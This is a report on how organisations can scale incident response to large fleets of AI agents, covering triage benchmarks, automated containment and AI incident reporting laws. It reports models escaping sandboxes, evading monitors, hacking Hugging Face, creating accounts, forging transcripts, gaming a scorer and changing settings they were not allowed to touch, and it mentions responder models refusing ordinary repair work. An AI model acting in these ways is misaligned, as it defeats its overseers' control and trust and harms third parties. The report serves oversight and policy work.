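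The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives a much larger number, about 19,660 in early December 2026. That was up from about 17,629 in mid-September, an increase of roughly 25 a day. Software compiles the monitor from news articles, and the count includes hazards as well as incidents. Recent entries include a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service about the dangers of AI, and Tesla's plans for self-driving cars. Two entries from December 4 cover the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

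The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, and that attention has shifted among the 14 themes it uses to sort the coverage. The lower share doesn't mean that AI has become safer, since the share also falls when journalists write more about new products or company profits. A response team needs to know how many incidents occur per task, which news coverage doesn't measure.

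MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes human review of AI incident reports as increasingly impractical, and the tracker uses language models to classify them. If people find it hard to classify a few hundred new incidents a year, a company with hundreds of alerts a day will find it much harder.

### The log reviews of 2026

The companies' own records hold far more cases than the public databases. According to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September 2026. In each, a model had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The incidents included models bypassing safeguards, escaping from sandboxes and trying to avoid monitors. The sources expected the total to grow.

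The number is alarming, but it covers very different kinds of events. Some happened in the outside world and others in internal tests, including tests where the companies were trying to make a model misbehave. The total includes failed attempts, and many of the events would count as near misses at most. Most are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

A low rate of misbehaviour can also produce such a total, because the companies run their models through hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Mills cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Anthropic designed those tasks to be solvable only by escaping, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower.

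For its own review, OpenAI is working back month by month through about 50 petabytes of logs, which it estimates would take a person 66 million years to read (Zahn, *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*). The search runs on about 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than half a million dollars a day. After a broad search, AI systems go through the results three more times before human investigators look at individual cases.

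By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, as Reuters also reported in *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). The company sends a notice when a model has bypassed an organisation's security controls or disrupted its services, and says it does so even in doubtful cases. A notice therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agents broke in or saw private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the Hugging Face intrusion as still the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found. As in the invented company, only a small part of what the investigators search seems to be serious, but they have to search all of it to find that part.

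Even after software has done the first search, such a review can leave a lot of work for people. If 30,000 episodes remain, the invented company's 28 analysts would need about 60 working days to examine them at 20 minutes each, or about 360 at two hours each. According to Mills, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that OpenAI's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". New alerts keep arriving during a review, and often the same few people are qualified to handle both.

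## How can response capacity keep up with deployment?

Suppose the invented company has grown from 10,000 agents to 100,000. It now gets 5,000 alerts a day, 50 of them real incidents. It has to hire ten times as many analysts, reduce the human work each agent creates, or run only as many agents as its staff can look after.

Grouping and automatic triage reduce the work most directly. Grouping puts alerts with the same cause into one case. If it reduces the 5,000 alerts to 1,000 cases and software closes half of those as false alarms, 500 cases reach a person. Before, 28 analysts handled that load, though keeping the waits short would again take 32.

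If the software wrongly closes 4% of the real incidents, the company misses two a day, or 730 a year, and nobody is looking for them. The other 48 a day still need investigating. At 20 hours each, they take 960 hours a day, which requires 160 analysts on top of those doing triage. If the 48 come from ten faults, and staff investigate each fault once, 33 analysts are enough. At this size, real incidents take more staff time than false alarms, and the best way to save that time is to fix each fault properly the first time.

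### Grouping alerts

Grouping software puts alerts in one case when they share features such as a model version, tool, error message or time. It would have grouped the retailer's 412 bad refunds this way. It helps most when a single faulty update sets off thousands of alerts.

Grouping alerts can hide a real incident if one alert is put in the wrong group. For example, an analyst might close a group of 40 network errors as harmless when one of them was an agent probing another company's server. Such mistakes are easy to make when several things go wrong at once. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran three test applications with about six faults active at a time, and found that 39%, 47% and 76% of the applications' alerts could have belonged to more than one fault. The best of the ten methods they compared grouped alerts by fixed rules and used a language model only for diagnosis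 and repair. It linked 77.5% of the faults to at least one correct alert, which is a fairly lenient measure. An analyst should therefore check a few alerts in a group, including the oddest one, before closing it.

### Automatic triage

A miss rate of 4% is possible in tests, but most designs do far worse. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a test called ALERT-BENCH from a four-day recording of network activity. It has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. An AI agent had to search the records for evidence and then either dismiss each alert or pass it to a person. Five common designs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. Even at 40%, the invented company would miss 20 incidents a day.

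The agents often treated an empty search as proof that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, but 30.3% when at least one search found something. Having an agent review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then divided the job among four agents. The first plans the investigation and commits to a verdict, and the second runs the searches. The third challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and the fourth makes the decision or asks for more evidence. Alerts are also harder to dismiss, because an empty search no longer counts as evidence that an alert is harmless. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. Only about a dozen of the alerts it sent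 were false alarms.

This test was easier than it looks. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a simple filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts. Nobody would know that in advance, and the five common designs failed anyway. But the result is weak evidence about cases where harmful and harmless alerts look the same. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and current models may do better.

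High accuracy can hide missed attacks because most alerts are harmless. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 was right about 34 of 35 alerts, or 97.1%, but it missed one of the five real attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught every attack in a different set of 100 alerts and raised four false alarms. That test gives the model the relevant evidence, so it leaves out the search for evidence, where the agents on ALERT-BENCH went wrong.

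The most realistic results come from *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), which used real alerts from a large company's security team. Its system writes a triage guide from the analysts' past decisions and revises the guide until it misses no threats in a set of 100 old alerts. If no version manages this, every alert goes to a person. On later alerts, the system caught all the threats in three of four categories, but only 80.7% in the fourth. At that rate, the invented company would miss almost ten incidents a day. Even in the largest category with a perfect score, which had 66 real threats, the true miss rate could be as high as 4.5% by the rule of thumb from the retailer's tests.

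Chen and colleagues also recommend checking a sample of the alerts the system closed, and rebuilding the guide as soon as a miss turns up. If the invented company rechecked 50 of its 500 automatically closed cases each day, it would need about three more analysts and would find a missed incident roughly every five days. These checks would catch few of the missed incidents, but over a month or two they would show whether the miss rate was rising.

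### AI systems that diagnose and repair

AI systems that can find and fix faults would save the company more time than automatic triage, because its analysts spend most of their time on investigation. Current tests of these systems use faults in ordinary online services, such as a wrong setting or an overloaded database, so they cover only part of what responding to an AI incident requires.

*ITBench-AA* (2026), built by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis with IBM, tests whether a model can identify every component at fault in a failed system from its saved logs and settings. The model scores zero if it misses one and loses points for each component it wrongly names. The best score rose from 47% in May to 56.2% by late November, according to Artificial Analysis' running list of results, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) set a similar task. *Incident-Arena* (Fu,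 Drabla and colleagues, 2026) had agents repair live applications, one incident at a time. SRE-Marathon added about 60 faults over an hour, at a rate that quadrupled from start to end.

| Benchmark | Task | Best system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH | Dismiss or escalate 1,247 alerts | Four agents on GPT-4.1 | 3.1% of attack alerts missed |
| ITBench-AA | Name all the faulty components in recorded incidents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% |
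| Cloud-OpsBench | Find the cause of 754 recorded faults | Best of 11 models | 78% on one application, 68% on another |
| Incident-Arena | Repair 20 live incidents | GPT-6 Astra | 64.3% |
| SRE-Marathon | Group, locate and repair overlapping faults | Kimi K2.5 with rule-based grouping | 41.3 out of 100 |

In about a third of Lyu's cases, GPT-5 identified the right cause without gathering all the evidence needed to confirm it, so a team that acts on such a diagnosis is relying partly on a guess.

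The agents in Incident-Arena typically made their first correct change quickly, within 3.3 minutes. Yet 41% of the runs that included every correct step still failed, because the agent either stopped before the service had recovered or went on to change something else. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, while the cost more than doubled.

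Some of the failures resemble the incidents a responder is supposed to fix. In 448 of the 1,948 failed runs, the agent changed a setting the task didn't allow it to touch. In an earlier version of the test, an agent gained the ability to run its own code on the machine that graded it. A company that uses agents to repair incidents should give them narrow permissions and monitor them.

Under heavy load, no method in SRE-Marathon repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. The conditions were harsh, since each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes and the agents got one short turn every two minutes. Tian and colleagues also used fairly cheap models. As faults piled up, one agent filed nine times as many incident reports per turn but looked at only about 50% more of the system's data. It fully handled 16.7% of the faults in runs with five faults, and none in runs with about 60.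 Some methods left users worse off than if nobody had intervened.

For now, the best use of AI here is probably to draft a first analysis that a person checks. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes this arrangement for failures in the company's own software-building systems, where Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. That figure measures only speed, and a fast wrong answer can waste time. Still, if such drafts halved the 20 hours an investigation takes, the invented company would need 80 fewer analysts.

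### When the responder shares the fault

An AI responder is least useful when it has the same weakness as the system it is checking. The retailer's faulty model had learned to favour answers that closed a complaint quickly. A triage system built on that version might well close an alert about a late refund because the customer was satisfied.

In ALERT-BENCH, the five common designs all used the same model, and all five missed the same 26 attack alerts. If their misses had been independent, the expected number, from multiplying their miss rates, would have been only about nine. Some of the 26 may have been hard to detect, and two were identical to ordinary activity, so the shared model is not the only possible explanation. But several checks by one model clearly provide less protection than their number suggests. At the invented company, two systems that each miss 4% of incidents would both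 miss the same incident about once every 12 days if their misses were independent, but twice a day if they had the same blind spots.

A shared model can also cause both systems to fail in other ways. Planted text that misled an agent will be in the logs that the responder reads, and may mislead the responder too. If the developer or a government withdraws the model, as happened with Fable 5, the company loses its agents and its responder at the same time. The responder may also refuse the work, as commercial models did at Hugging Face. Fu and colleagues ran into similar refusals from safeguards against hacking, though their tasks were ordinary repairs.

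Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, also recommend keeping a second model ready. The backup costs money to test and maintain, and it may share some weaknesses with the first model even if it comes from a different developer.

### Severity levels and automatic containment

If the hypothetical company keeps 28 analysts, an alert waits almost six hours on average. Severity levels let analysts handle the most serious alerts first. With seven analysts on duty and 20 minutes per alert, an analyst becomes free about every three minutes. If only 5% of alerts get the top level, those wait about three minutes, and the others wait barely longer than before.

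The weak point is the grading, since a serious incident marked as minor goes into the six-hour queue. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends investigating performance problems automatically, sending unusual behaviour to human review, and escalating anything related to security immediately. This scheme could miss a failure like that of the retailer's agent, which was closing complaints faster than before, because a monitor could record the change as an improvement in performance.

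A grade based on what an agent can do is harder to get wrong. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests matching monitoring to each deployment's risk, so an agent that can move money would get more attention than one that drafts newsletters. Similarly, Meghnagi and colleagues would grade incidents partly by the data and tools the model could have reached.

OpenAI's experience suggests that severity levels can keep the human workload small. IT Brief Australia reported that the company monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations, or roughly seven a day, were rated moderate severity and went to staff, many of them deliberate tests. None reached the highest level. However, these figures don't include the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were running elsewhere.

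A backlog of alerts is less dangerous when containment doesn't require approval. If software pauses an agent as soon as an alert arrives, the harm stops while the alert waits for review, though the company loses the agent's work in the meantime. With 5,000 alerts a day, about 200 of the 100,000 agents would be paused at any moment if each pause lasted one hour, and 1,250 if each lasted six. Most companies could tolerate either figure, and the people an agent might harm are better off. The exceptions are agents whose sudden absence is dangerous, as in a hospital.

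A faulty monitor could still pause the whole fleet. The company could let software pause up to 5,000 agents at once and require a person to approve any more, but that limit would slow the response if all the agents did share a fault. The on-call analyst should therefore be able to lift the limit with a single command.

### Playbooks that software can run

Software can carry out many of these decisions if the playbook is in a form it can read. CoSAI recommends CACAO, a format from OASIS that allows this. A CACAO playbook has a start, an end and steps between them that may run commands, branch on a condition, run in parallel or call another playbook. Some steps can be instructions to a person. The table shows how the retailer might use CACAO for late refunds.

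| Step type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Start | The alarm for a late refund without an approval code goes off |
| Action | Software revokes that agent's access to payments |
| Parallel | Software copies the logs and messages the agent's owner |
| If | Software checks whether other agents on the same model version have similar alerts |
| Playbook action | If they do, software runs a separate playbook that restores the earlier version |
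| Action, manual | If they don't, an analyst reviews the case |
| End | Software records the result |

The first three steps take seconds. One playbook can work for every refund agent because the alert includes the agent's identifier. The company can digitally sign the file so it can tell if anyone, including an agent, has changed it.

Somebody has to write, test and update each playbook, and an error in one repeats every time it runs. Two of CoSAI's sample playbooks contain a step of type "decision", which isn't in the framework's list of step types, so software that follows the list strictly couldn't run them. Such a mistake is easy to fix before an incident but harder to fix during one.

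### An inventory of agents

The playbook works only if the company knows which agent an alert concerns, who owns it and which accounts it uses. If an analyst spends five minutes per alert finding this out, 500 alerts a day take almost 42 hours, or the work of seven analysts.

A live inventory gives each agent an identifier that appears in all its log entries and requests. The identifier links to a record of the agent's model version, tools, credentials, named owner and deputy, and how to stop it. According to Meghnagi and colleagues, an AI incident has at least four natural owners, from the security team to the legal office, and without a clear division of duties none of them responds. They believe most organisations now have an inventory of their AI systems, but a list of systems is not detailed enough, because one system may run thousands of agents with different permissions.

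At this scale, a list that staff fill in by hand will soon be out of date. The company can keep it current by refusing credentials to any agent without an entry, and by having agents that start other agents pass on their owner's name. These rules slow down teams that want to try something quickly, and some will look for ways around them. An agent that creates its own accounts, as OpenAI's did, won't add them to the list either. But the list makes such accounts easier to spot, because any activity without a valid identifier is suspicious.

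### Reserve staff and drills

Even with all this automation, a bad update could still send 5,000 cases to people in one day, the surge that would take a team of 32 about two months to clear. If the company could call on 50 trained people from other departments, each handling 18 cases a day, the backlog would be gone in less than five days. Training each of them for four days a year would cost roughly one full-time salary, and the company would also lose some of their ordinary work during an emergency.

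Small companies could share a response team, since one shared team needs less spare capacity than several separate ones. But if all its clients run the same model, a fault in that model will affect them all at once, and the team will have too few people to help any of them adequately. A shared team should therefore serve clients that use different models, or keep extra staff in reserve.

In a peak-load drill, a company would replay a day of old alerts at ten times the usual rate, hide some known incidents among them, and take away the AI triage tool or a senior engineer halfway through. It would then count how many of the hidden incidents its staff found and how quickly they contained them. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend having both people and AI systems test controls, but using AI only where an agent that exceeded its limits couldn't harm a critical system.

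Some drills need to involve other organisations. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* brought government and industry together to practise sharing information about AI incidents. Its second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Discussion exercises like these can show who would call whom, but responders need a live drill to measure how long a queue gets.

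### Letting capacity limit deployment

The company can also start from the number of alerts its staff can handle:

maximum agents = alerts staff can handle per day ÷ alerts per agent per day that reach staff

Each agent does 50 tasks a day, the monitors flag one task in 1,000, and a tenth of those alerts reach a person, so each agent generates 0.005 alerts a day for human review. If 32 analysts work at 85% of capacity, they can handle about 490 alerts a day, enough for 98,000 agents. But 60 investigators can finish only 18 incidents a day at 20 hours each, enough for 36,000 agents. The company with 100,000 agents would therefore be running almost three times as many as its investigators could handle.

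A company can't know these rates before it deploys a new kind of agent, so it should release the agent in stages. A first stage of 1,000 agents would produce about seven real incidents in two weeks, enough for a rough estimate of how often they occur and how long they take to handle. It would probably miss a fault that appears once in 10 million tasks. The company should begin each later stage only after measuring these rates in the previous one.

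Caps on autonomous tasks allow finer control. If the backlog grows, software can cut each agent from 50 tasks a day to 30, which reduces new alerts by 40%. The company could also have people approve the riskier tasks, but if 1% of its five million daily tasks needed one minute of approval each, that would occupy 139 people.

The model for halting releases comes from Google, whose book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes how the company keeps its online services running. A team sets a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and the 0.1% allowed to fail is the error budget. Developers may release new features until the budget runs out, and then releases stop until the service is back within its target. Google also limits each engineer to two incidents per 12-hour shift, because it found that an incident takes about six hours of work, including the follow-up. A badly overloaded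 team can hand responsibility for a service back to its developers.

The invented company could copy both rules. With a budget of one incident per 100,000 tasks, it could have 1,500 incidents a month before it had to stop expanding. It would also stop if any top-level alert waited more than 15 minutes, or if one in ten containments took longer than an hour. Writing these limits down in advance matters because the pressure to expand is strongest when the agents seem to be doing well.

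The analogy fails in several places. Failed web requests are mostly alike, and a user can try again. AI incidents range from a wrong refund to a break-in at another company, so counting them all together makes little sense, and the budget for the worst kind should be zero. Google also sees a failed request almost at once, whereas an AI incident may stay hidden for months. A company with poor monitoring would appear to have plenty of budget left, and better monitoring would use it up faster, which gives managers a reason not to look for incidents.

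A freeze may also help less with AI agents than with an online service, where changes cause many of the failures and stopping them usually makes the service more stable. Stopping expansion does nothing about the 100,000 agents already at work, and a deployer may have little say over when the developer changes the model. The halt therefore needs a second stage that reduces the agents' tasks or permissions. Finally, Google's error budget mostly concerns its own users, who can go elsewhere, but Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests and never agreed to any budget.

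The larger difficulty is commercial, because a company that limits its agents gives up work they could have done, and its competitors may not limit theirs. If executives can quietly raise the limit every quarter, it won't restrain anything, so any change should need approval from someone who isn't responsible for growth.

### Measuring whether capacity is keeping up

Four measures show most of what a company needs to know, though each can mislead.

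| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first harmful act until someone recognises it | It leaves out incidents that nobody has found |
| Time to contain | From recognition until the harm stops | An average hides the worst cases |
| Backlog age | Age of the oldest unreviewed alert at each severity level | It improves if software closes alerts too readily |
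| Share of agents with a tested stop | Agents whose stop worked in a recent test, divided by all agents in the inventory | It leaves out agents that aren't in the inventory |

Meghnagi and colleagues suggest that boards see the average time to detect and to contain each type of incident, the share of systems that keep proper logs, and the results of the latest drill. Averages alone can mislead. If a team contains 99 incidents in ten minutes each and the hundredth takes nine days, the average is about two hours and twenty minutes, which is far from the time any of them took. The board should also see the median, the slowest case, and the number of real incidents found among the alerts that software had closed.

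Each response figure should appear next to the number of agents in use. Suppose the number of agents doubled in a year, and the time to contain the slowest tenth of incidents rose from half an hour to three hours. The response team is not keeping up with deployment, even though it may look more productive because it contained twice as many incidents as the year before.

A tested stop should mean that someone has stopped the agent, or an identical copy, within the past three months and confirmed that its credentials no longer worked and its queued tasks did not run. If a company reports 95% coverage of 100,000 agents, there are still 5,000 that it hasn't shown it can stop. Those agents should not be able to make payments, use outside systems or do anything else that is hard to undo until someone has run the test.

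## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

When the invented retailer's agent paid out $24,720 in late refunds, the retailer's lawyers had to check whether any law required the company to report the incident. The main AI reporting laws would not have, because the European Union's AI Act requires reports only for incidents with serious consequences, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois cover only developers of the most powerful models. If the agent had also shown customers one another's bank details, older laws on personal data would probably have applied.

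A reporting threshold is the test for whether a company must report an event to an authority. A reporting clock is the time the company has to do so, counted from a moment specified in the rule. The table compares the main reporting duties in laws written for AI.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Sellers of high-risk AI systems | A fault that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Formally August 2, 2026; in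 practice December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incidents", which under the Code include serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
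| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | 15 days; 24 hours for an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers | January 1, 2026 |
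| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | State agencies; in New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services | In New York, $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Start of 2027 |

### The two European duties

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, judges creditworthiness or helps run critical infrastructure. The company that sells the system under its own name must report to the regulator of the country where the incident happened. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early-warning system that lets regulators spot harmful patterns. DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined. Under the draft guidance, property damage is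 assessed by how significant the property is and whether the damage is permanent, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

This duty, set out in Article 73, has applied since August 2, 2026 on a literal reading of the Act's consolidated text, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the high-risk regime. The European Parliament wanted the necessary standards and support to be ready first. The amended *Article 113* delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It doesn't list Article 73, which is in a different chapter, among the delayed provisions.

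However, the postponed sections contain the test for whether a system is high-risk. Until that test applies, no system is legally high-risk, so Article 73 has nothing to cover. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists incident reporting among the delayed obligations. This reading is more convincing, and under it companies have about a year left to prepare for the first of the two dates.

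The omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) becomes the sole supervisor and receives the incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A retailer's supplier that rents its model from another company would still report to national authorities.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations carries this risk. Developers of these models must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They must do this "without undue delay", but Article 55 gives no number of days.

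The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack involving its model or the theft of the model's weights. It has ten days to report a death, and fifteen to report serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental-rights law. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. A developer that hasn't signed must still report without undue delay, but has to show by other means that it did.

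### The state laws

SB 53 applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm: tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

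The fourth requires no harm, but the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that New York and Illinois define the term as California does. Their 72-hour deadlines are shorter than California's, but they therefore cover no more incidents.

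A California report includes only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement describing it and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public can't obtain the report through a records request. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor can see the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed, and that the Office of Emergency Services will start publishing a report on the incidents in 2027. According to O'Melveny, large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also regularly send the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state might learn about incidents below the reporting threshold from these assessments.

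California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with similar or stricter standards, and developers can then meet their state reporting duty by following it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). No current federal rule seems likely to qualify.

### The federal position in the United States

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the laws that could apply in particular cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, and some federal laws add duties for healthcare and finance. If none of these laws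 applies, a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it.

This leaves companies much discretion over disclosure. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test conducted by an outside lab. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

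In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to disclose incidents involving their models "immediately" and to repair any damage without delay. Days later, the force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, as Hoefer reports. The voluntary key practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published the next day set up channels for sharing control incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

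No general reporting law therefore backs the White House demand. Companies may still comply, since the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June without such a law. But they can't tell whether "immediately" in the demand means within an hour or within a week, or whether they must report a failed escape attempt.

Congress has considered firmer rules. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, Merken and Scarcella report. Another proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions. Neither had become law by the end of November, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before the current session ends in early January 2027.

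### China and South Korea

Wei and Heim found that only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. China's mandate is in its interim measures on generative AI, which require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities (Convergence Analysis, 2024).

AI incidents can also fall under China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents. A 2023 draft would have given companies one hour to report the more serious ones, including any that caused direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000), which is less than a thousandth of California's financial threshold. The final version, in force since November 2025, keeps the one-hour limit for operators of critical infrastructure and gives most other companies four hours.

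South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of very large models to set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to submit the results of their risk management to the science ministry. These requirements don't include a deadline for reporting each incident.

### California and the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the first real test of these thresholds. At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

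Three of the four categories were easy to rule out, since nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is harder, and in July Arnold and Llerena noted that public accounts didn't reveal whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, after Snow had spoken, METR's investigation found that agents had worked on fooling the automated scorer and that some had forged parts of their own transcripts, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer.

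The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI either. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that it was meant to elicit an attack on a real company.

The remaining condition is that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to meet. They argue that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm the law describes. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and about 700 agents did both at once. Snow's reading is defensible, but later evidence has made it less so than it was in August.

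In practice, California relied on what OpenAI chose to publish. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation of the hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### The European Union and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It had good reason to report because it had signed the Code, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Commission's guidelines also treat such breaches as serious incidents. Reporting is also fairly safe because, according to act legal, the Commission has made clear that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

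Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to file a report. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act did require one, though it may not in future cases. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack, and Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also doubts that OpenAI had to report it.

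Much of the dispute is about whether the harm meets the Act's definition, which requires death or serious harm to health, disrupted infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding. Serious harm to property is the closest fit, but Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, so the damage was hardly permanent, and permanence is one of the tests in the Commission's draft guidance. A signatory to the Code would find it hard to ignore the five-day limit, but a developer that never signed could reasonably argue that it need not report.

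The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before its release on the EU market, which could apply to the attack because OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption wouldn't cover its part in the attack, but the case for exempting the unreleased model is much stronger.

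Article 55 gives a good reason not to read the exemption broadly. It requires developers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and the mention of development would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. However, that wording is in the duty to manage risks, not the duty to report incidents. The Commission may therefore find it easier to show that OpenAI managed risks badly than that the company had to report the result.

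According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later discovery known as the RubyGems incident. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported.

### The Commission's inquiry

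The Commission is now examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude models got into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the material insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026, drawing on Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

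According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, so its questions went well beyond whether OpenAI had reported correctly and on time.

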